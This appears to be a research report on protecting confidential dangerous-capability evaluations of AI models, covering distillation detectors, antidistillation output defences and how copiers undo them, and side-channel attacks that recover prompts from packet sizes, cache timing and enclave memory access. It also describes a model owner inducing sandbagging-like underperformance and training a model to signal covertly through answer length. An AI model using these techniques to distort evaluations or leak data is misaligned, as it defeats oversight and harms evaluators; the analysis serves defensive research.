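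Benchmarking on a public AI service may already have been mistaken for copying. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous post from November 2026 whose writer said Anthropic had accused their company of distillation. The writer suspected that the company's automated benchmarks had triggered the accusation but published no evidence. Anthropic had not commented two days later.

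The parties could compare the prompts with those from other honest tests instead of with customers' questions. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't distinguish an evaluator that only grades the answers from one that also trains on them, because both submit the same prompts. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* calls a defence "complete" if honest clients can use the model freely and "sound" if it catches clients that try to copy the model. A detector that reads only prompts can't be both complete and sound when honest and copying clients send identical prompts.

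A detector can find prompts that a test doesn't need. Requests to reveal hidden reasoning are the clearest example. According to 许, Anthropic's classifier blocks attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside special tags. Such a classifier can judge requests without a long history, so it would suit an enclave. Some tests need the reasoning, so the parties would have to agree on an exception for them.

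### False alarms over many sessions

If each of *N* honest sessions has a probability *p* of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is *Np*. If the sessions are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Both figures depend heavily on whether a published false-alarm rate applies to a request, a block of queries or a whole session. The table shows this for 100 honest sessions of 200 prompts, except in the first row, where each session fills one window of 1,500.

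| Detector | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic windows | 0.3% per window | 0.3 | 26% |
| PRADA on images | 0.6% per 50 queries | 2.4 | 91% |
| Anthropic's classifier, if its rate applies to each request | Just under 0.1% per request | About 20 | Nearly 100% |
| PRADA on text | 51.6% per user | 52 | Nearly 100% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% can make most alarms false if copying is rare. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is a copying attempt and the detector catches it. The other 999 sessions produce about three false alarms, so about three out of four alarms come from honest evaluators.

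The real figures could be much worse, since Liu and colleagues measured the 0.3% on ordinary text. Sessions are also not independent when an evaluator reuses its test, because a virology test that looks like an attack once will probably look like one every time.

A false alarm could prevent or distort the test result. If an alarm cancels the test, an owner that expects a bad result has a reason to propose an oversensitive detector. If the detector blocks single requests instead, the scoring program may count the missing answers as failures, which makes a dangerous model look safer. An alarm should therefore trigger a review while the enclave completes the test and keeps the result.

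### An evaluator that spreads its prompts

A patient evaluator could hide a few copying prompts in each session. If 5% of a 1,500-prompt window is for copying, the evaluator gets 75 useful answers per window and needs about 13 windows to collect nearly 1,000. At a detection rate of 59% per window, the chance of avoiding an alarm in all 13 is 0.41¹³, or about one in 100,000. This figure overstates the owner's protection because the 59% is an average over different attacks, and an evaluator whose prompts closely resemble honest ones could escape detection every time.

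An evaluator trying to copy the model is much harder to detect when sessions are smaller. If each session has 100 prompts, five of them for copying, the evaluator needs 200 sessions to collect 1,000 answers. At a detection rate of 1.2% per session, it should expect 2.4 alarms. But an honest evaluator might cause just as many, because false-alarm rates in the same experiments ranged from 0% to 1.2%, depending on the window size. The parties could require large sessions or limit the total number of prompts.

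On a public service, an attacker can also split its prompts among many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, cites an earlier test of prompt content that identified only 12–31% of the accounts in a campaign. Khilar's own method uses the times at which requests arrive and answers finish, without reading the prompts, because accounts that share software tend to take turns in a recognisable pattern. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, it ranked the others above unrelated accounts in at least 92% of comparisons, for several ways of distributing the requests.

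This method would be of little use in a confidential evaluation. It can detect that accounts share software but not why, so it can't distinguish copiers from a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts. In an enclave, the prompts normally come from a single test program anyway. The owner also knows which organisations take part, though two allied institutes could still each submit half of a set of copying prompts.

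### What an alarm reveals about the test

The alarm depends on the evaluator's secret prompts, so it leaks information about them to whoever receives it. With an honest detector and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, an honest session leaks about 0.03 bits on average. A dishonest owner could design a detector to leak far more, for example by raising an alarm whenever a prompt mentions a particular pathogen. At one bit per session, 78 sessions could reveal the list of ten topics from the earlier example.

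The owner could learn what a test is about without using suspicious code. With the traffic-window detector, it could supply virology questions as the sample of "ordinary" prompts. The detector would then raise an alarm for most tests but not for one about virology. The evaluator therefore has to check the comparison data as carefully as the program, and the owner must not be able to change the data between sessions.

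A detector that remembers earlier sessions creates another leak. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied a filter that protects image classifiers from adversarial images, which attackers alter slightly to cause mistakes. The filter stores a fingerprint of each query from every user and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one. An attacker can therefore find out whether somebody has submitted an image by submitting it again and seeing whether the filter rejects it. In a test on 1,000 previously submitted images and 1,000 others, this attack identified all the previously submitted images with no false positives.

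Debenedetti and colleagues did not test copying detectors for this leak, but they argued that PRADA would have it if it kept one record for all users. They noted that existing detectors kept a separate record for each user, which made them easy to evade with several accounts. If a detector in an enclave kept a shared record, anyone who could submit prompts and see its alarms could check guesses about which questions another evaluator had used. For example, if that evaluator had chosen 200 questions from a published bank of 400, someone else could find out which ones by submitting each of the 400 in its own session.

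### Who receives the alarm

The parties can limit the leak by releasing at most one alarm per session, after the last prompt. If the session instead ended as soon as the detector found signs of copying, the stopping point would leak information too. Pal and colleagues suggest alarms of increasing severity, which would help a company's security team but also reveal more.

Sending the alarm to a neutral reviewer protects the questions better. The reviewer opens the sealed prompts, and the owner hears about the alarm only if the reviewer finds evidence of copying. The owner then learns nothing from false alarms, as long as the review doesn't visibly delay the result. But rival states may not agree on a reviewer, a problem that also arises in other disputes over a test. Sending the alarm only to the evaluator would help a dishonest evaluator avoid detection, because it could adjust its prompts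 until the alarms stopped.

The parties could also agree beforehand on the kind of prompts the evaluator may submit. The evaluator might register a sealed sample of its questions, the number of repetitions, and a promise not to ask for hidden reasoning. The detector would compare the actual prompts with this sample, so an alarm would mean that the evaluator had departed from its plan, and an honest test would no longer look suspicious merely because it was about viruses.

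Somebody other than the owner would have to approve the sample, because it reveals the test's topics. They would have to check it thoroughly, because a dishonest evaluator could get its copying prompts past the detector by including them in the sample from the start. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the comparison data with attack prompts, the detector caught only 0.3% of windows with the same share of attack prompts and raised an alarm for 62.7% of harmless windows.

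### No published system yet

No published system appears to run such a detector inside a confidential evaluation. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on stored prompts, outside an enclave, and companies run their own detectors on traffic they can read. Computing power should not be an obstacle, because the traffic-window detector uses a small language model to represent the prompts and simple statistics to compare them.

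The detector's false-alarm rate on real dangerous-capability tests is still unmeasured. Evaluators could get a first estimate without an enclave or a rival's cooperation by running the detector on their own old tests. They could then add known copying prompts to see how many it finds.

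## Altering outputs to spoil copying

If a detector raises no alarm, the evaluator still leaves with the model's answers. The owner could instead alter the answers so that a student model trained to copy the original would learn little from them, while ideally a reader could still see what the original can do. Researchers developed these defences for public AI services. In a confidential evaluation, the owner would apply them to the transcripts the evaluator receives, which could also distort the test.

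### Choosing tokens that teach badly

The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the model picks each token. The owner doesn't know which student a copier will train, so Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a small model of the owner's, called the proxy, as a stand-in:

1. The owner calculates which tiny change to the proxy's weights would most harm its performance on a chosen task, such as maths, and stores a second copy of the proxy with that change.
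2. Before each new token, both copies compute a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. For each token, the owner subtracts the original copy's log-probability from the worsened copy's and divides by the size of the change. The result is Δ.

If Δ is positive, training the proxy on that token would make it worse at the task. The teacher, here the owner's model, then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

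exp(log *p*(token)/τ + λΔ(token)).

Here *p* is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. The parameter λ sets how much the teacher favours harmful tokens. At λ = 0, the teacher samples as usual.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the teacher would normally sample one token 60% of the time and another 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, so the teacher samples the second token 64% of the time.

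Savani and colleagues tested the method on maths problems, with different models as teacher, proxy and student. At a high enough λ, the student did worse than it had before training, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature could make the answers equally useless for training, but it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used the same three models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87% to 82% and the student's from 57% to 34%. It also made the teacher take 2.9 times as long to answer.

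They proposed a cheaper rule, which combines the probabilities of the teacher and the proxy:

new probability ∝ teacher's probability^(1 − γ) × proxy's probability^γ.

This method makes the teacher avoid tokens that it considers much more likely than the proxy does, because those tokens probably reveal knowledge the student lacks. At γ = 0.65, the method took 1.6 times as long as normal and lowered the student's accuracy to 39%, while the teacher's accuracy was 82%.

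### Building the defence into the model

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the teacher's last layer. The training keeps the final answers correct while pushing the probabilities of the reasoning tokens away from those that proxy students would predict. Giving about three times as much weight to pushing the probabilities away reduced the accuracy of both teacher and student to nearly zero.

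At the recommended setting, two teacher models improved at maths by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points. Small student models trained on their answers scored 8 to 39 points lower than the comparison students on tests of maths and common sense. The paper describes the comparison students in one place as trained on the original teacher's answers and in another as untrained, so it is unclear what the drop measures.

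A newer method, from *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026), changes the teacher model's style without changing its weights. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the teacher's activations as it generates text. Depending on the list, the teacher rambles, digresses into an unrelated problem, tries a wrong approach before correcting itself, or writes in dense jargon. Mixing these styles reduced the maths accuracy of four student models by roughly 6 to 12%.

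### Nine simpler defences compared

An owner can also alter answers after the model writes them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) compared nine such defences. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in maths, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers, then trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each altered set.

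A second model paraphrased every answer with increasing freedom. To plant errors, the teacher wrote plausible but wrong solutions to replace a random share of the correct ones. The other defences removed the reasoning or cut off long answers. The table shows how well each student did and how the altered answers scored in maths.

| Defence | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Maths score of the altered answers |
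|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| Errors in 5% of answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75% |
| Errors in 15% | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68% |
| Errors in 30% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 13% |
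| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect, and only on maths. The maths test had 500 problems and the code test 164, so each of these student scores has a standard error of about 2 points from chance. Most of the other differences could be noise. Jiang suggests that the defences work poorly on code because a program already contains the steps of its solution.

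Even the one large effect may be partly an accident. The defence edits responses after they are complete, so removing only the reasoning should not change the accuracy of the final answers. Instead, their maths score fell from 78% to 13%, which suggests that the defence often deleted or damaged the answers too. In that case, the student did badly partly because it trained on broken answers.

A rewrite designed to harm the student model may work better than a plain paraphrase. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that training on rewritten reasoning reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, to about 10%, close to the score expected from guessing.

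### How copiers undo the changes

Most of these experiments assume a copier that asks each question once and trains on the answer. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (June 2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed how much the results depend on that assumption. They argue that any claim about a defence should state how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and which features of the service it can use.

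One test of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 GSM8K problems and five values of λ that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. The defended answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages before training required no extra queries and raised the student's score above its untrained level at all five settings. Doubling the number of queries, so that the copier could ask again after a wrong answer, almost cancelled the defence at the three mildest settings.

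Some services let users write the start of the model's answer. When Libon and colleagues began every answer with the word "First", the student gained about 5 more points. At all five settings, with enough queries, it nearly matched a student trained on normal answers. When the first token was an ordinary one, the rest of the answer contained far less noise.

Allouah and colleagues tested a copier that makes no new queries but gives more weight in training to the answers that help its student model most. This raised the student's accuracy under antidistillation sampling from 34% to 52%, only 5 points below that of a student trained on normal answers. Under their own rule, which takes less compute, it raised accuracy from 39% to 49%.

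The other defences have similar weaknesses. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that a 14-billion-parameter model could rewrite their altered answers into good training material. In some styles, the long detours even seemed to help, because they left more detail to learn from. *JudgeStealer* (2026) reports that a defence much like DOGe had little effect on an attack that copies a model's ability to judge other models' answers.

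A well-equipped copier would also continue training the student after distillation, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many solutions to problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students on answers from antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the damage to the student almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. At the highest strength it persisted, but mainly because the teacher had become so inaccurate.

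They also tested summaries of the reasoning, which several AI companies release in place of the full text. They used a small, weak model to expand the summaries into approximate reasoning, then trained a student on it. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well as one trained on the full reasoning. This held for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, though the students had at most 3 billion weights and the tests covered only maths. Removing the reasoning may therefore do little to prevent copying if the evaluator still receives a summary of each step.

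The parties to a confidential evaluation can block some of these attacks by forbidding the evaluator to write the start of an answer and by fixing the number of runs. But they can't stop the evaluator from cleaning, rewriting or reweighting the transcripts on its own computers. The evaluator can also use its scoring rules to discard answers with planted errors, and if the scoring is automatic, it can use the same scoring for reinforcement learning.

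These experiments used thousands of training answers, while an ordinary test might produce 200 answers. Jiang notes that a defence's effect may depend on the amount of data. A small set gives the copier fewer good answers to learn from, but nobody seems to have measured whether that makes the defences stronger.

### Linking the answers given to different accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, LADS, that leaves each answer's quality intact. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens, and software generates those numbers from a starting number called a seed. LADS groups prompts with similar meanings, counts how many prompts each account has sent in each group, and derives the seed from the group and the count.

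If 50 accounts each send the same question, and it is each account's first question in its group, all 50 get the same seed and therefore the same answer. A copier that controls the accounts pays for 50 answers but gets only one distinct answer. An account that asks the question twice gets two different seeds, so its answers vary as much as they would without the defence.

In a simplified case without prompts, where *K* accounts each collect *T* answers, the error from limited training data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). Under LADS, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*T*, so extra accounts don't help. In an experiment with real prompts, the teacher answered ten wordings of each problem, and wordings in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time. Training on normal answers raised one student's GSM8K score from 44% to 73%, while training on answers generated this way raised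 it to 63%. For a student trained on code, the gain fell from 15 points to 8.5.

LADS would do little against a single evaluator in one enclave session. The evaluator acts as one account, and LADS guarantees each account independent answers of normal quality. So the test result stays valid, but the evaluator can train on the transcripts as though there were no defence.

The owner could count each session as a new account. An evaluator that repeated its test in a second session would get the same answers, so it could not collect many solutions to one question, though it could still send different questions each time. An honest evaluator could no longer measure how much the score varies, because ten sessions would give identical results and add no new evidence. Diao and colleagues recognise a similar problem for large evaluations that use many accounts, and recommend giving these evaluations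 access without linked seeds.

LADS might help if two allied institutes pooled their answers to similar questions. But the enclave would have to keep the number of prompts in each group secret, since it reveals the topics of the test.

### How altered answers distort a test

A defence that weakens a model's answers makes the model look safer on a dangerous-capability test. At the lowest strength that Javaheri and colleagues tested, the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by a tenth. If a model would normally score 22% and the alarm threshold is 20%, the same cut would lower its score to 19.8%. An owner that wants a low score could therefore insist on a strong defence, citing the risk of copying, and get the same effect as sandbagging.

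The less compute-intensive rule from Allouah and colleagues may be especially unsuitable for dangerous-capability tests, because it suppresses knowledge that a strong model has and a weak one lacks, and these tests try to measure that difference. The loss on school maths was only about 6 points, but a small proxy can already solve many such problems. The loss could be much larger on questions that only the strongest models can answer.

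Planted errors falsify the result directly. An evaluator that knew the error rate could try to correct for it, but the effect varies by subject. In Jiang's experiment, errors in 15% of answers lowered the maths score by 13% but the code score by only 1%, probably because much of the deliberately wrong code still passed its checks. By contrast, even a light paraphrase lowered the code score by 9%, since small changes can break a program, but left the maths score unchanged.

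Defences can also spoil a model's reasoning while leaving its score intact. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases where antidistillation sampling produced a correct final answer after reasoning full of meaningless tokens and mixed languages. Li and colleagues had another model check samples of reasoning from their defended teacher models, and it judged 19 to 31% of the samples unnatural.

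If the reasoning is missing, evaluators at least know that they lack evidence of deliberate failure. Altered reasoning could mislead them. For instance, a model that knows the answer could appear to be trying wrong approaches because the owner has changed the style of its reasoning. Such changes can be hard to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that keeps the text coherent by altering only a few influential parts of the reasoning.

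The risk is greater if the owner alters answers only for suspected copiers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay recommend doing this without telling the suspects, so that copiers waste money on bad data. Since honest tests can look like copying attempts, an evaluator could unknowingly receive altered answers and report the wrong result. In an enclave, the evaluator can check for this in any code it is allowed to read, but it can't do so on a public service.

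### Scoring the answers before altering them

The obvious remedy is to score the original answers inside the enclave:

1. The model answers every question normally.
2. A scoring program marks the original answers and fixes the result.
3. A second program alters the answers.
4. The enclave releases the result and the altered answers, and either deletes the originals or seals them for a possible dispute.

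Scoring the outputs before altering them prevents the defence from affecting the score. This order works easily for paraphrasing, planting errors and removing reasoning, because all three alter finished text.

Antidistillation sampling and DOGe act while the model is writing, so the enclave would have to run the test twice, once normally for the score and once with the defence for release. With DOGe, it would only need to switch the last layer between runs. With antidistillation sampling, the two runs together would take about 3.9 times as long as a normal test, based on the GSM8K measurement. The evaluator would also receive unscored answers. On a task for an AI agent, the model might take completely different steps in the second run.

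Both parties also have to trust the scoring program. This is easy if each question has one correct answer or if a program can test the solution, as with code. It is much harder for a long answer about a laboratory procedure, which an expert would normally judge. A language model could apply the evaluator's scoring rules, but the owner might suspect that it scores too harshly, and the evaluator might worry that the tested model could write answers that score higher than they should.

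The parties could first test the scorer on answers from a public model that human experts have also marked. Allouah and colleagues did a small check of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used to rate how easily a reader could follow and verify a model's reasoning. On 30 samples, its ratings differed from a person's by an average of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Agreement about the readability of maths doesn't show that a model can judge whether a dangerous procedure would work, so a weapons test would need its own check with experts in that field.

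Scoring inside the enclave also removes most of the value of human review. The evaluator's experts would see only altered answers, so they couldn't tell a scoring mistake from a planted error. They might also miss things the scoring rules don't cover, such as a dangerous idea in an answer that the program marked wrong.

The enclave could release a few original answers, chosen at random, for experts to read. If the program marked 10% of the answers wrongly, a sample of ten would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one mistake. Ten originals are much less useful for training than 200, and unlike altered answers they are reliable evidence of what the model can do. Once the enclave has scored the test and released the sample, the altered answers add little that an evaluator could safely use, so the owner could withhold the remaining answers.

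## What timing, message length and memory use reveal

An enclave that releases only a score still exposes how long the model runs, the sizes of the encrypted messages that cross the network, and which memory addresses the processor reads. Anyone who can observe these side channels may learn something about the test or the model without breaking any encryption.

A language model produces an answer in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. During decoding, it produces the other tokens one at a time, each based on all the text so far. Most online services send tokens to the user as they appear, so the duration of an answer is

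time to first token + sum of the gaps between later tokens.

| Signal | What it mainly depends on | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | The length of the prompt, and whether the machine has already processed its beginning | The user, and anyone watching the connection |
| Gaps between tokens | The model, the hardware and any methods used to speed up decoding | The same |
| Packet sizes | The number of characters in each token or group of tokens | The same |
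| Total time | The length of the answer | The same, and anyone who sees a run start and end |
| Memory addresses | In some software, the words of the prompt and answer | The machine's operator |

### Reading encrypted answers by their length

Common encryption methods hide a message's text but not its length, because they add a fixed number of bytes. If they add 100 bytes and each token is sent in its own packet, packets of 104, 105 and 103 bytes contain tokens of four, five and three characters. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn lists of token lengths into plausible sentences.

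McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify only the topic of a prompt. They sent 28 commercial models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and arrival times of the answers and tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure on which perfect detection scores 100% and guessing about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, and between 71% and 84% for those from Google and Amazon. The classifiers usually did better with packet sizes than with timing. For Mistral Large, they scored 100% using sizes alone and at most 64% using timing alone.

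The paper also projects that for those 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even when other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. This projection is less certain, because a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, it would raise about a dozen false alarms for every conversation about money laundering it found.

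Someone watching an evaluation has an easier task, because every prompt is a test question and only the subject is unknown. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case with medical and legal prompts, each set divided into ten topics. Its classifier used the length of each token and how many arrived together. Across six ways of deploying a model, it identified the right topic for 73–98% of the medical prompts and 81–93% of the legal ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

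They also tried to reconstruct whole conversations:

1. The attacker holds many conversations with the same service and records the traffic.
2. A retrieval program finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
3. A language model writes an answer in the same style, using only tokens that match the observed lengths.
4. A second model guesses the prompt. The attacker submits several guesses, keeps the one with the most similar traffic, and repeats the process.

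This succeeded for 95% of conversations on average, but the researchers counted any reconstruction with at least 50% similarity as a success. The medical prompts followed a template, so the examples from the second step already had a similarity of 0.94 to the real prompts, and the later steps raised it to at most 0.96. For the legal prompts, the later steps raised similarity from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The experiment is therefore better evidence that traffic reveals the subject of a question than that it reveals the wording.

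Neither team used an enclave, but an enclave would not have prevented these attacks, because the packets must leave it to reach the user.

### Probing a shared cache

While a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache. Many services keep these results for a while so that they can skip part of the work if another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the first token arrive sooner. An attacker who knows how someone else's prompt begins can test a guess at the next word by adding it to the known text, submitting that as a prompt and timing the reply.

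*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested three published attacks of this kind on undefended servers. One of them recovered the first token of a hidden name or similar detail in 92% of cases on a model with 14 billion weights, 33% on one with 8 billion and 6% on one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to read a prompt, so the time saved is easier to notice. Some services also store complete answers and reuse them for similar questions. An attacker could then tell which of ten medical topics another user had asked about in 96–99% of trials.

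These attacks work only if the attacker can submit prompts to the same running system. If the evaluator tested the model on a public service, the model owner could do this and check whether a particular question was in the test. Nobody else can submit prompts to an enclave that runs one evaluation and then shuts down. Test items often begin with the same instructions, so an enclave that has to erase the model's memory between items can keep the stored results for those instructions and still save some time.

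### Memory addresses inside an enclave

Attacks on memory work inside enclaves. An enclave encrypts the contents of its memory, but the operator's software still helps manage that memory and can observe which parts the program uses. This can reveal information about the text whenever the memory addresses the program uses depend on that text.

One such program is the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens before the model sees it. It starts with single characters and repeatedly looks up neighbouring pairs in a table to decide which to merge. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on Intel TDX, which turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The attacker first submits known prompts to find out where each table entry is stored. When another user's prompt arrives, the attacker records the addresses the tokenizer reads, translates them into table entries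 and repeats the merges. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked the model itself, also inside Intel TDX. In many models, most of the units, called neurons, in each layer output zero for any given token. Some software saves time by not reading the weights of these inactive neurons, so which weights it reads depends on the token. The operator can block access to the memory pages that hold certain weights. Each attempt to read them then causes an interruption, which the operator records before letting the program continue.

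The attacker recovers the text one token at a time. Using its own copy of the model, it tries the most likely next tokens in order until one activates the same neurons as in the recorded pattern. Fifteen yes-or-no observations could in principle distinguish the 32,000 tokens in a small vocabulary. In tests on five models, watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover prompts and answers almost perfectly. The recovered text scored above 0.95 for every model on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which identical texts score 1. Watching the neurons slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%.

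The attack works only if at least part of the model runs on an ordinary processor, using software that skips inactive neurons. When only the less active half of the neurons ran there, the attack still recovered the text perfectly from three of the five models, but it failed almost completely on one. The attacker also needs the model's weights. Jo and colleagues consider keeping the weights private as a defence, but this doesn't help an evaluator, because the model owner already has them. An owner that hosts the enclave would also control the memory.

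Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). The studies of Intel TDX assume that the operator can't observe memory access inside the GPU, but data still has to travel between the GPU and the ordinary processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined 4,394 such transfers on Nvidia's enclave hardware and found that large ones took noticeably longer, which could reveal their size. The paper presents this as a potential leak and does not reconstruct any text from it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side channels in token-by-token generation among the open problems for enclaves.

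### A sealed batch and a live session

An evaluation can avoid most of the network signals by running as one sealed batch. The evaluator uploads an encrypted file of questions, and the enclave processes them all before sending out a single result file. A model owner that doesn't host the enclave sees only the sizes of the two files and when the run starts and finishes.

The total time can still carry about as much information as a score. Suppose a model answers 200 questions one after another, writing 50 tokens a second and averaging 500 tokens per answer. Ignoring the short time it needs to read the questions, the run takes 2,000 seconds. If the owner expects a duration between 1,600 and 2,400 seconds and can measure it to the nearest second, the duration carries at most 9.6 bits, compared with 7.7 for the overall score.

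The duration of a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests could reveal the score. If a refusal takes 50 tokens and a full answer takes 500, each refusal shortens the run by nine seconds. If the lengths of full answers have a standard deviation of 150 tokens, random variation changes the total time by about 40 seconds. An owner that knows the typical lengths could therefore estimate the number of refusals to within about five, even if the parties had agreed to send the score only to the evaluator.

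A dishonest owner could also train a model to write exactly 500 tokens normally and 1,000 when a question mentions a particular pathogen. The run would then last ten seconds longer for each such question. As with leaks through the score, checking the software would not reveal this.

A live session, in which the evaluator sends questions one by one and receives each answer as the model writes it, exposes far more. A model owner that can watch the connection sees a separate series of packets for each of the 200 answers. The owner is also better prepared than the attackers in the experiments, who had to collect examples by querying someone else's service, because it can run its own model on practice questions about every topic in a catalogue and record the traffic.

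The owner can learn the topic list even if some answers are misclassified. If the test has 20 questions on each of ten topics and the classifier is right 73% of the time, it will correctly classify about 15 of the 20 answers on each topic. But the published accuracy is for choosing among ten topics, and choosing among 1,000 would be much harder.

Sealing the batch does not hide memory addresses from the operator, but it makes the tokenizer attack harder. The attacker must first submit known prompts, and a sealed run accepts none from outside. An owner could still include known prompts in its own code, perhaps as a warm-up to check that the model works. Restarting the tokenizer after any warm-up would move the table entries, making the addresses the owner had learned useless.

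### Traffic between processors

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so they are split across several that constantly exchange data while the model runs. Trask and colleagues warned after their 2024 pilot that the timing of this traffic could leak the model owner's proprietary information when evaluations move to larger clusters. The likely observer is the data centre's operator or another of its customers.

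*NVBleed* (2025) supports the concern with an attack outside enclaves. It reports that an attacker could use competing traffic and performance counters on the links between Nvidia GPUs to identify which of 18 applications was running. Two cooperating programs could also use the links as a covert channel, sending more than 70,000 bits a second with about 5% errors. Some of the leakage crossed between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud.

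According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the direct links between H100 processors are unencrypted, so protected traffic has to take a slower route through the host computer. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that the performance overhead of this encryption rises with the volume of traffic. Encryption hides the content of the traffic but not its timing, which might reveal how the owner has divided the model among the processors. In models that use different parts for different tokens, the timing might also depend on the test questions. None of these studies measured how much a large model would leak in a cluster of enclaves.

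### What the defences cost

The table shows the measured effects of the main defences. The percentages in the first three rows are detection scores for the topic of money laundering.

| Defence | Effect | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token | Detection falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | Slightly larger packets | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Five tokens in each packet | From 98.2% to 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts | McDonald and Bar Or |
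| Fake packets at random times | From 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | McDonald and Bar Or |
| A separate cache for each user | Cache attacks succeed at most 1% of the time | First token takes about 45% longer on a 14-billion-weight model | Yan and Zhang |
| Delaying every sensitive answer | Cache attacks almost never succeed | First token takes 417 milliseconds instead of 149 | Yan and Zhang |
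| Oblivious tokenizer look-ups | The addresses reveal little beyond the prompt's length | First token takes about twice as long for 2,000-word prompts, and no longer for 100,000-word ones | Lee and colleagues |

The first three results are for GPT-4o mini, for which these defences were unusually ineffective. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Zhang and colleagues also found that padding is often lost on the way to the user, because many websites receive padded text from an AI company and pass it on one token at a time, without padding. An evaluator could create the same leak if its staff read the answers on a web page.

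Online services accept partial protection because their users want to see text immediately. An evaluator can usually wait, so it can have complete protection against packet analysis while sending very little extra data. If each of 200 answers has at most 1,000 tokens of about 4.5 characters, the whole transcript is less than a megabyte. The enclave can pad every result file to one megabyte and send it once. The evaluator can pad its file of questions in the same way.

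Hiding the total time adds more overhead. In the example above, 200 answers of 1,000 tokens would take 4,000 seconds, so a release time that covers the longest possible run doubles the average wait from 33 to 67 minutes. A fixed release time is enough to hide the run's length from an owner that sees only when the result arrives. An operator could still notice when the processors became idle, so the enclave would have to keep them busy with dummy questions until the agreed time, which would also double the average amount of computation.

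Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, avoids most of the slowdown that the cache defences cause. In the tested setting, it lets through a user's first continuation of a sensitive text without delay and starts delaying answers when the same user quickly tries a second one. Ordinary requests still take about 150 milliseconds. Mirage is useful for a public service, but a sealed evaluation with its own cache doesn't need it.

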